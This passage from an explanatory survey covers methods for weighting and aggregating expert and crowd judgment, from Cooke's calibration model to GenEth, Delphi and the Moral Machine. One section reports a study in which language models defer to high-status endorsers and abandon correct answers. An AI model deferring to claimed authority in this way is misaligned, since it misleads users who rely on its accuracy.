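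If she had kept her medians but halved the width of her ranges, her information score would have doubled to 1.15. But five true values would have fallen outside her ranges instead of three, cutting her accuracy score to 0.014 and her weight to 0.016. Accuracy usually affects weights more than information does. Colson and Cooke (2018) report in *Expert Elicitation* that information scores within a panel typically differ by a factor of about three, while accuracy scores differ by several orders of magnitude.

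The analyst tries different cut-offs and keeps the one whose combined answer scores best on the calibration questions. To combine the answers, the analyst uses linear pooling of the experts' whole distributions. Averaging their quantiles is simpler but can go badly wrong. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, imagine one expert with a 90% range of 0 to 1 and another with 10 to 11. Averaging the quantiles gives a range of 5 to 6, where neither expert expects the value to be. On the beef question, the average of the 48 experts' medians was 533, while the median of their pooled distributions was close to 200, with or without performance weights.

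### Results from 33 panels

In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) analysed 33 studies conducted between 2006 and March 2015. The panels had 4 to 21 members and 7 to 17 calibration questions. Only 87 of the 320 experts with complete answers (27%) had a statistical accuracy above 0.05, a conventional threshold in statistics. About a third scored below 0.0001. The experts were all established specialists, but many gave ranges that missed the true value far too often.

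The weights can therefore be very unequal. On a panel about the damage from invasive species that ships had brought into the Great Lakes, only two of nine experts got any weight, 0.65 and 0.35. Their combined answer had an accuracy of 0.93 on the calibration questions, against 0.04 for the equally weighted answer. The median estimates were similar, but the equally weighted ranges were on average 34% wider.

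Performance weights beat equal weights on the combined score, accuracy times information, in all but one of the 33 studies. (The 2018 review counts 31 wins because it uses a variant in which an expert's weight changes from question to question.) The score was typically more than three times as high. However, in 15 of the studies one expert received all the weight. Cooke says that experts with no weight haven't been rejected, since a smaller group may already capture what they know. But a chatbot that presented such a result as the view of a panel would mislead its users, who might be hearing from one person. It should also publish the individual answers so that outsiders can recompute the weights and see what the other experts believed.

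### Whether the weights work on new questions

These comparisons favor the method because they use the same questions to set the weights and to test them. Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asked how the method performs on other questions and whether it gives experts a reason to report their beliefs honestly on each one. Cooke's scoring rule guarantees that honesty is the best strategy only over a large set of questions, so the guarantee is weaker for a panel that answers ten.

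The answers to the target questions seldom become known, so those questions can rarely be used for testing. Clemen instead removed one calibration question at a time, recalculated the weights from the rest, and tested the combined judgment on the removed question. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 9 of 14 studies. A result of nine or more would happen by chance about one time in five, and Cooke (2008) reports that Clemen found no significant difference between the two kinds of weights on new questions.

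Cooke replied that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights. Suppose one expert gives a coin a 0.8 chance of landing heads, another gives it 0.2, and the coin then lands heads half the time. The experts deserve equal weight, so the combined probability of tails is 0.5. If the analyst removes one tail, the first expert fits the remaining tosses better, and that expert's weight rises to 0.8. The combined probability of tails falls to 0.32, and the analyst then tests it on the tail that was removed. Removing a head lowers the combined probability of heads in the same way. Over ten tosses, this makes the combination look about a hundred times worse than it is.

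Colson and Cooke therefore set the weights with 80% of each study's calibration questions and tested them on the other 20%, averaging over every possible split. Performance weights had the higher combined score in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by chance about one time in a thousand. An update by Cooke and colleagues raised the count to 42 of 49. But the advantage was smaller than before, with a typical ratio of 1.4 instead of 3.4. In one study, of surgical procedures in San Diego, performance weights did worse no matter how the analysts split the questions.

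The gain also came entirely from information, meaning that performance weights gave much narrower ranges. In the update, their average statistical accuracy on the test questions was 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weights. Someone who wants a useful range may accept the lower accuracy, but someone who mainly wants to avoid overconfidence might reasonably prefer equal weights. The evidence is also limited because each test uses only two questions when there are ten calibration questions, and because the inventor of the method is an author of both papers. Still, the results count against Clemen's suggestion that the advantage disappears on new questions.

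### Reputation as a substitute

Calibration questions are hard to write, and it would be easier to weight experts by their standing in the field. In *Expert Status and Performance*, Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) tested this approach with 123 specialists in health, ecology and biosecurity at six workshops. The participants introduced themselves briefly, then rated themselves and one another from 0 to 10 on how well they would answer questions about the topic. They then answered five to ten factual questions, discussed the results and answered again.

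People largely agreed about who the experts were. In each workshop, the correlation between self-ratings and peer ratings was between 0.68 and 0.94, and people with more years of experience got higher ratings. But the ratings had no statistically significant correlation with accuracy in any workshop, before or after the discussion. The groups were small, and in five of the six the more highly rated people were slightly more accurate after the discussion, so a weak link is possible, but it would be a poor basis for weights. The average of a group's final answers usually did at least as well as its most highly regarded member. Citation counts don't look promising either. Colson and Cooke describe an earlier comparison in which weights based on citations could produce combinations with "unacceptably low" statistical accuracy.

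Language models also respond to status. In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) gave 11 models multiple-choice questions from four datasets in mathematics, law and medicine. They asked each question once on its own and eight times with an added line saying that a certain kind of person thinks the answer is, for example, B. In medicine, the person was a first-year student, a third-year student, a chief resident or a board-certified physician, and each endorsed the right answer once and a wrong one once.

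The models tended to follow higher-status endorsers more. One small reasoning model, a version of DeepSeek-R1, correctly answered 54% of the questions in one medical dataset on its own. A wrong answer from a first-year student lowered its score by 2 percentage points, and one from a physician lowered it by 36, to 19%. The model also became more confident when the physician misled it. A correct answer from the physician raised its score to 92%.

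Some deference is sensible, since a physician is more likely than a first-year student to know the answer. The models had no information that the physicians in this experiment were wrong half the time. But they also gave a label a great deal of weight without any record of how often people with that label are right, which calibration questions provide. Deference was strongest in mathematics, where a model could in principle work out the answer itself.

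The study may overstate the problem for the best current systems. Its models had at most 32 billion parameters, and Mammen and colleagues acknowledge that larger ones may behave differently. They also took each answer directly from the probabilities a model gave to the options, without any written reasoning first. The test is therefore weak for reasoning models, which might have corrected the error while writing out their reasoning.

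### The surprisingly popular answer

Some methods are meant to identify the best answer without calibration questions. In 2017, Drazen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed one in which people give their own answer and predict how others will answer. The method selects the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

Their best-known example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. It is not (Harrisburg is), but many people assume so because Philadelphia is a large and famous city. Suppose 65% of respondents say yes and 35% say no. Those who say yes expect 89% of people to agree with them. Those who say no realise that the mistake is common, and expect 73% to say yes. The average prediction is

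0.65 × 89% + 0.35 × 73% = 83%

"No" got 35% of the votes, more than the predicted 17%, so it is the surprisingly popular answer. It is correct, even though 65% voted "yes."

The method works because people who are unsure of the truth have to average over the possibilities when they predict how others will vote. Suppose everyone believes that 95% would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 65% if it were not. Anyone with some doubt predicts a figure between the two. Philadelphia is not the capital, so the real figure is 65% and the average prediction is higher. The true answer therefore always gets more votes than predicted, provided that people answer honestly, that each answer is more common when it is true, and that everyone correctly judges how people would vote in either case.

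The method can fail when people misjudge how common other people's views are. Suppose 10% of respondents say that the Moon landings were faked. They expect 30% of respondents to agree with them, while everyone else expects 5%. The average prediction is 7.5%, below the actual 10%, so "faked" is surprisingly popular. The believers have no special knowledge, but the other respondents underestimate how many of them there are.

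Researchers can find out how often this happens by trying the method on factual questions with known answers, but they can't do this for value questions. If 20% of people said that a driverless car should ignore age, and respondents had predicted 10%, the method would pick the minority's view. That minority might have thought about it more carefully, or the majority might not know many people who disagree with them. The votes and predictions would look the same either way.

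### Competence inferred from agreement

Cultural consensus theory, which Kimball Romney, Susan Weller and William Batchelder developed in the 1980s, estimates how much people know from how often they agree. It was designed for anthropologists, who may not know a community's answers before they ask. The basic model assumes that a person knows the community's answer to a yes-or-no question with probability *D*, called competence, and otherwise guesses by flipping a coin. Two people, A and B, then agree with probability

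agreement = *D*ᴀ*D*ʙ + (1 − *D*ᴀ*D*ʙ)/2

This means that doubling their rate of agreement and subtracting one gives the product of their competences. Suppose three people answer 200 questions. A and B agree on 172 of them, A and C on 145, and B and C on 140. The products are 0.72, 0.45 and 0.40, so

*D*ᴀ² = 0.72 × 0.45 / 0.40 = 0.81

A's competence is therefore 0.9, which makes B's 0.8 and C's 0.5. These figures, which the researcher calculated without checking any answers, imply that A is right 95% of the time, B 90% and C 75%, or odds of 19, 9 and 3 to 1. If B and C say yes and A says no, the odds in favour of yes are 9 × 3 / 19, or about 1.4 to 1, assuming both answers were equally likely to start with.

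This works only if there is one set of answers that everyone is trying to give, people don't copy each other's mistakes, and each person is about equally competent on every question. Even then, the result is what the community believes. If everyone shares a mistake, the mistake counts as the answer under the theory, and the people who make it most reliably count as highly competent.

The cultural consensus model can be badly misleading when a population contains two opposed cultures. Suppose 60 people hold one set of views on some yes-or-no questions, 40 hold exactly the opposite, and everyone has a competence of 0.8 in their own group's answers. Members of the same group then agree 82% of the time, and members of different groups agree 18% of the time. The model estimates the product of two people's competences as twice their agreement rate minus 1, which is 2 × 0.18 − 1 = −0.64 for a pair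 from different groups. Because the model assumes a single set of correct answers, it can fit this result only by giving one group a competence of 0.8 and the other −0.8. If it takes the larger group's answers as correct, it treats the 40 dissenters as if they knew the right answers and gave wrong ones on purpose, so it counts each "no" from a dissenter as evidence for yes.

The usual check would not catch this. Researchers use factor analysis to test whether one underlying pattern explains most of the agreement, often requiring the largest factor to be at least three times the size of the next. Here the two groups give opposite answers to every question, so a single factor explains all of it. If they had disagreed on only half of the questions, there would have been two factors in a ratio of 60 to 40, and the data would have failed the check. The negative competences are a warning sign,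 but someone who saw only the combined answers would miss them. Later versions of the theory allow for several sets of answers and would correctly separate the two groups, but they give a developer no reason to prefer one group's answers to the other's.

### Why values can't be calibrated

Cooke's method avoids that problem because the analyst has answers that don't depend on what the panel thinks. Value questions have no such answers. Nearly every expert would get full marks on moral questions that almost everyone considers settled, such as whether slavery is wrong, so the scores couldn't separate good judges from bad ones. Harder questions would separate them, but the analyst would first have to decide which answers are correct, and experts would then earn weight by agreeing with the analyst.

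Another option is to give more say on values to the people who did best on factual questions. The evidence that accuracy carries over is weak even from one kind of factual question to another. Colson and Cooke warn against using general-knowledge questions, such as the population of Venice, for calibration. Experts do no better on them than other people, and their scores don't predict how well they will answer questions in their own field. If skill at estimating one kind of fact doesn't carry over to another, there is little reason to assume it carries over to value judgments.

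## GenEth and Delphi, one taught by ethicists and one by crowds

Nobody can calibrate people on value questions, so a developer has to decide on other grounds whose moral judgments count. The research project GenEth learns rules from cases on which professional ethicists agree, while another project, Delphi, learns from 1.7 million moral judgments, mostly from crowdworkers, people who do short paid tasks online.

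### Learning a rule from four patients

GenEth grew out of MedEthEx, a program that advises health workers on a single dilemma, whether to accept a competent adult patient's refusal of a treatment or try again to change the patient's mind. Two computer scientists and a philosopher explain how the program works in *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006). They follow the philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that people have several duties and that any of them can give way to a stronger one. The three duties that matter in this dilemma are to prevent harm, improve the patient's life and respect the patient's autonomy.

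An ethicist scores both actions on each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for full satisfaction. In one case, a patient refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life, because of long-standing religious beliefs. Accepting his decision scores −2 on harm, −2 on benefit and +2 on autonomy. Trying again to change his mind scores +2, +2 and −1. The ethicist judges that the health worker should accept his decision. The program subtracts the scores of the worse action from those of the better one and stores the differences, −4, −4 and +3. It trained on four such cases.

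| What the patient refuses, and why | Right action | Harm | Benefit | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A life-saving antibiotic, for religious reasons | Accept | −4 | −4 | +3 |
| A drug that eases some symptoms of a virus, because of false rumours about its safety | Accept | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| Chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, because he has convinced himself that he has no cancer | Try again | +2 | +2 | −2 |
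| Safe surgery on a disfiguring growth, probably because of depression | Try again | 0 | +4 | −2 |

The program then searches for a rule that gives the right answer in all four cases and never prefers the worse action. It uses inductive logic programming, a technique that learns explicit logical rules from examples. The rule it found prefers an action if the differences meet at least one of these conditions:

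- autonomy is at least +3
- harm is at least −1, benefit at least −3 and autonomy at least −1
- harm is at least +1 and autonomy at least −2
- benefit is at least +3 and autonomy at least −2

In plain words, the health worker should try again only if the patient's decision is not fully autonomous and the refusal would either cause some harm or give up a large benefit.

The dilemma has 18 possible cases, because the patient's decision is either fully autonomous or not, and the harm and the lost benefit each have three levels. The rule recommends accepting the decision in 11 cases and trying again in 7. A single training judgment can have a lot of influence. For example, the third condition comes only from the case of the chemotherapy patient, but it determines the answer in five cases outside the training set. An ethicist who thought the doctor should accept that patient's decision would probably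 want different answers in some of those five as well.

The training judgments came from very few people. Anderson and colleagues took them from a book by the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and from their own team's ethicist, and did not poll the profession. They write that their ethicist's views reflect a general consensus.

### From patients to drivers

*GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) extends the method to any dilemma with two possible actions, and illustrates it with a car that can take control from its driver. The program starts without a list of duties. The ethicist names the relevant features as the cases come up, and the program infers a duty to increase or reduce each one.

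GenEth begins with a rule that counts every action as preferable to every other, then tightens it until it gives no wrong answers. In the first case, a driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object, and the ethicist says that the car should not take over. The program can get this right by requiring that the better action be at most one point worse on autonomy. In the second case, a driver weaves in and out of his lane with nothing ahead of him. The ethicist says that the car should take over, which is two points worse on autonomy, so the program also counts an action as preferable if it does better at keeping the car in its lane.

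After six cases, the rule has five alternative conditions. An action is preferable if it does better at staying in the lane, preventing a collision or preventing harm to people. It is also preferable if it keeps closer to the speed limit and is at most one point worse on harm, or if it is at most one point worse on lane-keeping, autonomy, speed and harm.

The rule can contradict itself in a new case because meeting any one condition is enough to make an action preferable. Suppose a driver swerves out of her lane to avoid a pedestrian, and a car that took control would steer back towards him. Under the rule, taking control is preferable because it is better for lane-keeping, but leaving her in control is also preferable because it is better for preventing harm. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that a rule drawn from so few cases doesn't cover everything a driving system might face. If an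 ethicist added this case, the program would have to tighten the lane-keeping condition.

The contradiction is a serious flaw, but anyone who reads the rule can find it. GenEth can also show which condition produced a recommendation and which training case produced the condition. A driver who objects to the car taking over could look up the original judgment and dispute it. This makes GenEth much easier to inspect than a system that learns from a large body of text.

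### When the ethicists disagree

If two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts, GenEth reports a contradiction instead of averaging the judgments, and the ethicists have to explain it. They may have missed a relevant feature, or the scale may be too coarse. In the driving example, the ethicist decided that the harm scale was too narrow for a case with a bale of hay in the road and a vehicle close behind. The program then widened the scale from between −1 and 1 to between −2 and 2.

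Anderson and Anderson think the machine should not make the decision if the disagreement remains. MedEthEx follows the same principle, since it can learn only where ethicists agree. Anderson and colleagues see this as a reason to build advisers before autonomous machines, because an adviser can pass a hard decision to its user.

Requiring all the ethicists to agree has the advantage that a majority can't outvote the others. But it leaves the system with nothing to recommend on contested questions, where people may most want advice. The choice of ethicists also matters a great deal. Adding people with different religious or philosophical commitments can only reduce the number of cases on which everyone agrees, so a developer who wants the system to answer more questions has a reason to keep the panel small and like-minded. Patients and drivers have no say in either program, although they have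 to live with the result.

Anderson and Anderson tested GenEth on 28 multiple-choice questions from four areas: reminding patients to take medication, reconsidering a refused treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Five ethicists answered every question, and 123 of their 140 answers (88%) matched the program's. A majority of the ethicists agreed with the program on each question.

The result is less impressive than it looks, because the program had trained on about 60% of the questions. One of the five ethicists also worked on the project and agreed with the program every time. Without that person's answers, agreement falls to 95 out of 112, or 85%. The ethicist who disagreed most matched the program on 75% of the questions. Disagreement was highest on treatment refusal, the dilemma from MedEthEx, even though MedEthEx's creators had chosen medicine partly because they expected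 ethicists to agree more there than in other fields.

The test also can't show how GenEth would handle a divisive question. The program learned from cases its developers considered settled, so high agreement was to be expected. A fairer test would use new cases chosen by people outside the project and count how often the ethicists disagreed among themselves.

### How Delphi's 1.7 million judgments became labels

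Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built Delphi, a model that returns a short verdict on almost any everyday situation a user types in. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) reports that Delphi labels helping a friend as good, but helping a friend spread fake news as bad. It labels killing a bear as wrong, killing one to save a child as okay, and killing one to please a child as wrong. Few designers would think to write a rule for each of these cases, and this flexibility is the main advantage of learning from examples.

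The examples come from the Commonsense Norm Bank, which Jiang, Hwang and colleagues assembled from four existing datasets (*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, 2025 journal version). Nearly 90% of the entries come from one dataset, Social Chemistry, in which crowdworkers judged everyday actions and wrote rules of thumb such as "it is kind to protect the feelings of others."

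Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, trace much of the underlying material to Reddit, particularly a forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Where the datasets report who the crowdworkers were, most were white and lived in the United States. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the Norm Bank represents a narrow group of educated, white American crowdworkers. A user in Nairobi or Jakarta would therefore get advice based on the opinions of people who may know little about life there.

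The figure of 1.7 million also overstates how many separate judgments people made. The researchers used partly automatic methods to turn each rule of thumb into its opposite. The rule about protecting feelings produced a second entry, "it is rude to protect the feelings of others," with the answer that this is false. About 478,000 entries are yes-or-no statements like this one. For the other 1.2 million, the researchers combined actions with different contexts, turned statements into questions and varied the wording and punctuation. These changes help the model handle the many ways people write, but one crowdworker's opinion can appear several times as a result.

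Each description of a situation has one of three labels (positive, negative or discretionary, meaning up to the individual) and a short phrase such as "it's rude." The label doesn't show how many people would have chosen a different one. If 55% of people think it is wrong to skip a cousin's wedding, and 95% think it is wrong to steal from her, both entries can get the same negative label. A model trained on them has no direct way to learn that people are divided on the first question.

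### What 92.8% accuracy measures

Both the 2025 article and a revised version of the 2021 paper give Delphi's accuracy as 92.8%. The researchers measured it on 1,000 examples that the model had not seen in training. Three crowdworkers judged whether each answer was plausible, and the majority decided.

A majority of three is a weak test on divisive questions. Suppose that 60% of crowdworkers would find a particular answer plausible and 40% would not. Two or three members of a random panel of three will accept it with probability

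0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648

The answer then counts as fully correct about 65% of the time, although two people in five reject it. The opposite answer might well pass too. High accuracy on this test therefore shows that Delphi rarely says something most crowdworkers find absurd, but not that it represents the range of their opinions.

Jiang and colleagues compare Delphi with general-purpose language models. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 60.2% without any examples, and the later GPT-4 scored 79.5%. They conclude that developers need to teach models morality explicitly. However, their results suggest that part of the gap reflects unfamiliarity with how a particular group of people labels things. Showing GPT-3 a few examples raised its score to 82.8%, and Delphi reached 86.9% after training on only 0.1% of the data, or 1,700 examples. A model could learn the group's labeling habits from so few examples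 much more easily than it could learn morality. The comparison models are also old, so the gap is weak evidence about current systems.

### Where Delphi goes wrong

Some of Delphi's mistakes come from its respondents' narrow background. It classified eating with the left hand as normal in India and Sri Lanka, where many people find it unclean and offensive. Adding more respondents from the same population would not fix these mistakes.

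Delphi also makes mistakes that hardly any person would make. It rated "mass genocide for greater good" as neutral, apparently because the pleasant phrase at the end offset "mass genocide". A crowd can't judge every strange combination of words, so the model has to extrapolate, and the resulting errors don't reflect the views of the people who trained it.

Talat and colleagues point out that some of Delphi's verdicts aren't moral judgments. The verdict that it's bad to drink soy milk if one is allergic to soy is sound medical advice, and the verdict that Mormons shouldn't drink coffee reports a religious rule. Since every verdict has the same form, a user can't tell whether it is moral, medical or religious.

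The researchers tested Delphi for prejudice by combining 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 social groups. Delphi denied the right in 1.3% of the 8,094 combinations. The rate was 6.1% for groups defined by wealth or class, such as poor and homeless people, and zero for those defined by gender or sexual orientation. But when the researchers changed "have the right" to "should have the right," denials fell to 0.2%. Delphi may sometimes have treated a statement like "Poor people have the right to own property" as a claim about how the world works, when the researchers meant it as a moral claim. If so, part of the measured prejudice came from the wording of the test.

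### Prediction or verdict

Delphi's creators describe it as a model of what people think. Talat and colleagues object that it is prescriptive in practice, whatever its training data contained, because calling an action wrong tells people how they ought to act. They note that the original paper highlighted outputs that its authors considered approximately correct. One was that pregnant women should not drink coffee, a matter on which medical opinion is divided. If Delphi only predicted opinion, its outputs would have been judged by whether they matched what the respondents thought.

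Talat and colleagues also object to averaging moral judgments. In 1907 the statistician Francis Galton reported that the average of fairgoers' guesses at the weight of an ox came very close to the true weight. Talat and colleagues argue that treating morality the same way is a category error, since the ox has one weight that anyone can check. An average of moral judgments usually reflects the majority or the status quo. Their example is hostility towards Roma people, which most people share in some parts of Europe. A model trained on opinions there could learn that hostility and return it as a moral verdict.

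Talat and colleagues also think that averaging opinions cuts off the process by which moral views improve. Slavery once had wide support in the United States, and people changed that by arguing with the majority. They call a model like Delphi "populism without democracy" because it relies on majority opinion without letting anyone debate the result. Nobody is responsible for its verdicts either, since the crowdworkers never saw the questions that users later asked.

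Jiang and colleagues reply that Delphi predicts judgments and does not prescribe moral truth. In the journal version, they say they release the Norm Bank without necessarily endorsing its contents, and that Delphi is not ready to guide people's everyday moral decisions. The online demonstration carried a warning against using its output as advice.

This reply works for the data but is less convincing for the output. "It's rude" is a verdict rather than a description of people's opinions, and a warning elsewhere on the page doesn't change what the sentence means. The developers could easily have fixed this by training Delphi to state whose opinion it was predicting, as in "Most of the American crowdworkers we asked would call this rude." The objection is therefore strongest against Delphi's wording and the uses that follow from it, and weaker against predicting moral opinion in general. A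 labelled prediction could still reinforce a prejudice, as an opinion poll could.

The creators' attempts to correct Delphi are harder to reconcile with their reply. They assumed that all groups should have all the rights in the declaration, and treated every denial of a right as an error. A purely descriptive model should reproduce its respondents' prejudices. Jiang and colleagues instead collected new judgments on 78,131 questions from the public demonstration, many of them about race, gender and other identities, and trained an improved model on them. The rate of denials fell from 1.3% to 0.7%. They may well have been right to do this, but they were using their own moral standard to decide which of the crowd's opinions the model should learn.

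Another version of Delphi adds ten moral rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill." It breaks a description into parts, collects verdicts on each part from Delphi and from the rules, and looks for the overall judgment that leaves the fewest contradictions. Its verdict on genocide in the service of a greater good changed from neutral to negative. Accuracy on deliberately difficult questions rose by 3.7%, while accuracy on the Norm Bank fell by 2.0%. The fall is small, but it shows a system can improve by its designers' moral standards while getting worse at predicting the crowd's judgments.

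This version of Delphi is closer to GenEth because it defers to a philosopher on some questions. Both teams also trace their method to John Rawls. In 1951 he proposed looking for moral principles that would explain people's considered judgments about particular cases, and he later argued that principles should also correct those judgments. His procedure would exclude some crowdworkers and perhaps some ethicists, because he restricted it to "competent" judges, whom he defined by qualities such as reasonableness, ordinary knowledge of the world and sympathy with other people's interests.

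### Do ethicists deserve more weight?

The choice between the two designs depends partly on whether ethicists are better than other people at moral judgment. Anderson and Anderson, who created GenEth, write in *Machine Ethics* (2007) that everyone makes ethical decisions daily but that this doesn't make everyone an expert, because the field "requires much study and experience."

The philosopher Peter Singer gave the classic argument for this view in *Moral Experts* (1972). He was replying to philosophers who thought their profession had no special authority to tell people what to do. Singer argued that their training helps moral philosophers spot bad arguments, that they understand moral concepts better than most people, and that they can spend their working day thinking about moral problems. Someone who has gathered the facts and had time to think should reach a sound conclusion more often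 than someone who has not.

The argument is plausible but hard to test, because nobody can directly measure how often philosophers' conclusions are right. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found a way to test part of it without knowing the right answers. The order in which people read two moral problems doesn't affect the right answer to either, so a person whose verdicts depend on the order is making some kind of mistake. If training improves moral judgment, we might expect it to reduce such mistakes.

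*Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012) tested professional philosophers, other academics and people outside universities on pairs of moral problems. One well-known pair involves a runaway trolley that will kill five people. In one version, a bystander can divert it onto a track where it will kill one person. In the other, the bystander can stop it only by pushing someone into its path. People who read about the push first tend to judge the diversion more harshly. The philosophers' judgments shifted with the order about as much as everyone else's. The order also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards, which suggests that some of them fitted their principles to verdicts that depended partly on the order.

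In a second experiment, published in 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to think about other versions of the problem, but the effects did not shrink. They were also no smaller among philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion or were experts on the issue.

These results count against giving ethicists' verdicts extra weight on this type of problem. They are a particular problem for GenEth because its ethicist enters cases one after another. If the order changes a verdict, the program will build that change into its rule and apply it to cases nobody has considered. A developer could easily reduce this risk by giving the cases to several ethicists in different orders and discarding the cases whose answers depend on the order.

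The experiments hardly test Singer's claim that philosophers are better at finding relevant information and exposing bad inferences, because trolley problems provide all the facts and leave little room for argument. An ethicist who has worked in a hospital may know that patients who refuse chemotherapy often misunderstand their prognosis, and this could help a doctor who has never thought to ask. Such knowledge is a good reason to consult ethicists, but it doesn't follow that their votes should count for more once everyone has heard them.

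Experts and laypeople may also differ in what they find helpful. *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice* (2023) reports an experiment in which people chose between ethical advice written by a person and by an AI system. Participants recruited online preferred the AI's advice in 311 of 517 choices (60%). Clergy and academic specialists in ethics and decision-making preferred it in 61 of 110 (55%), which is too close to an even split to show a preference. The expert sample is small, so the two groups may not differ. The experiment measured which advice people liked, and people can like advice because it is well written or tells them what they want to hear.

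### Agreement on verdicts, disagreement on reasons

The tests of GenEth and Delphi compare verdicts, but two people can reach the same verdict for different reasons. In one of GenEth's training cases, a driver is far above the speed limit with no excuse, and the ethicist says the car should take control. The stored scores give taking control a four-point advantage on obeying the speed limit and none on preventing harm. Another ethicist might agree with the verdict only because speeding endangers people.

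The two would count as agreeing in the test. But suppose the driver is speeding on an empty desert road, where she endangers almost nobody but herself. Under GenEth's rule, the car would still take over, because the rule's condition concerns the speed limit. The second ethicist might leave her alone out of respect for her autonomy. A developer who had recorded only the verdicts would have had no warning of this disagreement. The same is true of Delphi, where a crowdworker's "it's wrong" could rest on harm to others, a religious rule or disgust.

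Reasons matter even more for an adviser than for a car. A user who hears only that she should not report a colleague can obey or ignore the advice. If she also hears that the evidence is thin and the colleague could lose his job, she can check whether this is true and decide how much it matters to her. The advice can help her even if she ends up disagreeing with it.

MoReBench, a test that Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues published in 2025, contains 1,000 moral scenarios in which an AI system either advises a person or has to act by itself. The researchers worked with 53 specialists in moral philosophy to write more than 23,000 criteria for good and bad reasoning, about 23 for each scenario. A criterion might require the model to recognise a particular person's interests, weigh two considerations against each other or avoid a harmful suggestion. The test grades the model's reasoning as well as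 its final answer, and it allows for more than one defensible conclusion.

The researchers found that a model's results on tests of mathematics, programming and science did not predict how well it would do, and that larger models were not reliably better. They also asked models to reason within five ethical theories, using a separate set of 150 examples. The models handled Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism and Immanuel Kant's ethics of duty better than the other three.

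This is a more defensible role for ethicists than GenEth gives them. People who disagree about whether to report the colleague can often agree that a good answer should mention the risk to his job, so the experts don't need to agree on the verdict. But the criteria still contain value judgments about which considerations are essential to a scenario, and 53 philosophers may overlook things that nurses or religious believers would notice at once. A developer could ask such people to propose criteria too.

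A high score also doesn't show that the stated reasons produced the recommendation. A model could mention every consideration on the list and then give the answer it would have given anyway. A researcher could test for this by changing one relevant fact, such as making the evidence against the colleague overwhelming, and seeing whether the advice changes.

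## The Moral Machine data and the averaging of moral preferences

Delphi's labels don't show disagreement, but the Moral Machine's creators kept each visitor's answers separate. This allowed another team to model each respondent and average the models, and later researchers to work out how much influence a minority has under this averaging.

### Thirteen crashes per visitor

The Moral Machine website opened in June 2016. Each session presents 13 dilemmas about a car whose brakes have failed. In each one, visitors choose between two outcomes, each of which kills one group and spares another. The groups contain one to five characters, such as a girl, a male executive, a homeless person or a cat. The dilemmas vary nine factors, including the characters' age, sex, fitness and social status, how many would die, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally.

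In *The Moral Machine Experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues analysed 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to be spared than elderly ones.

Awad and colleagues describe the respondents as arguably close to the internet-connected, tech-savvy people interested in driverless cars. About 493,000 filled in an optional survey about their age, education, sex, income, politics and religion. These characteristics made little difference, and none split people into groups with opposite preferences. For example, both men and women preferred to spare women, but women did so more strongly. Differences between countries were larger. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in a cluster that includes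 Japan, Taiwan and several Islamic countries.

### From clicks to an average respondent

In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) used 18.25 million of these answers, from 1.3 million people, to build a system that could choose for the car. They argue that programmers can automate such decisions by combining people's opinions, even though there are no agreed ethical principles to build in.

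Their method describes each option by 23 numbers, such as how many girls or elderly men it involves and whether they are crossing legally. Each respondent gets a weight for every number, and an option's score is the sum of the numbers multiplied by their weights. The bigger the gap between two scores, the more likely the respondent is to choose the higher one:

probability of choosing option 1 = Φ(score 1 − score 2)

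Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If someone's weights score sparing a child one point higher than sparing an adult, the model predicts that they will spare the child 84% of the time. The program looks for the weights that make the person's answers most probable. It then averages all 1.3 million sets of weights, counting everyone equally. In a crash, the car would score each option with the average weights and choose the one with the highest score.

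The individual models are rough because the program estimates 23 weights for each respondent from an average of only about 14 answered dilemmas. Noothigattu and colleagues expect averaging the models to cancel out much of the noise, though a shared bias would remain.

"A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making" compares the averaged model with a vote among the models of individual respondents, because the system couldn't be tested against what all 1.3 million people would choose in a new case. The two methods picked the same option in 98.2% of cases with two options and 95.1% of cases with ten. Averaging therefore loses little compared with voting, but the comparison doesn't measure how a minority fares, because the majority wins any vote between two options.

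### How often the minority wins

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, examined the averaging step in a simplified population with one majority and one minority. Everyone in a group has the same weights, represented by a preference vector of length one whose direction shows what the group cares about. The researchers asked how often the minority gets its way in contested cases, where the two groups prefer different options.

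Suppose that 70% of people care only about sparing the young and 30% care only about sparing those who cross legally. Written as weights on youth and lawfulness, the majority's preferences are (1, 0), the minority's are (0, 1), and the average is (0.7, 0.3). If one option is better on youth by 1 point and the other is better on lawfulness by 2, the majority's choice wins under the average weights by 0.7 to 0.6. The minority's choice wins only if the lawfulness gap is more than 7/3 times the youth gap.

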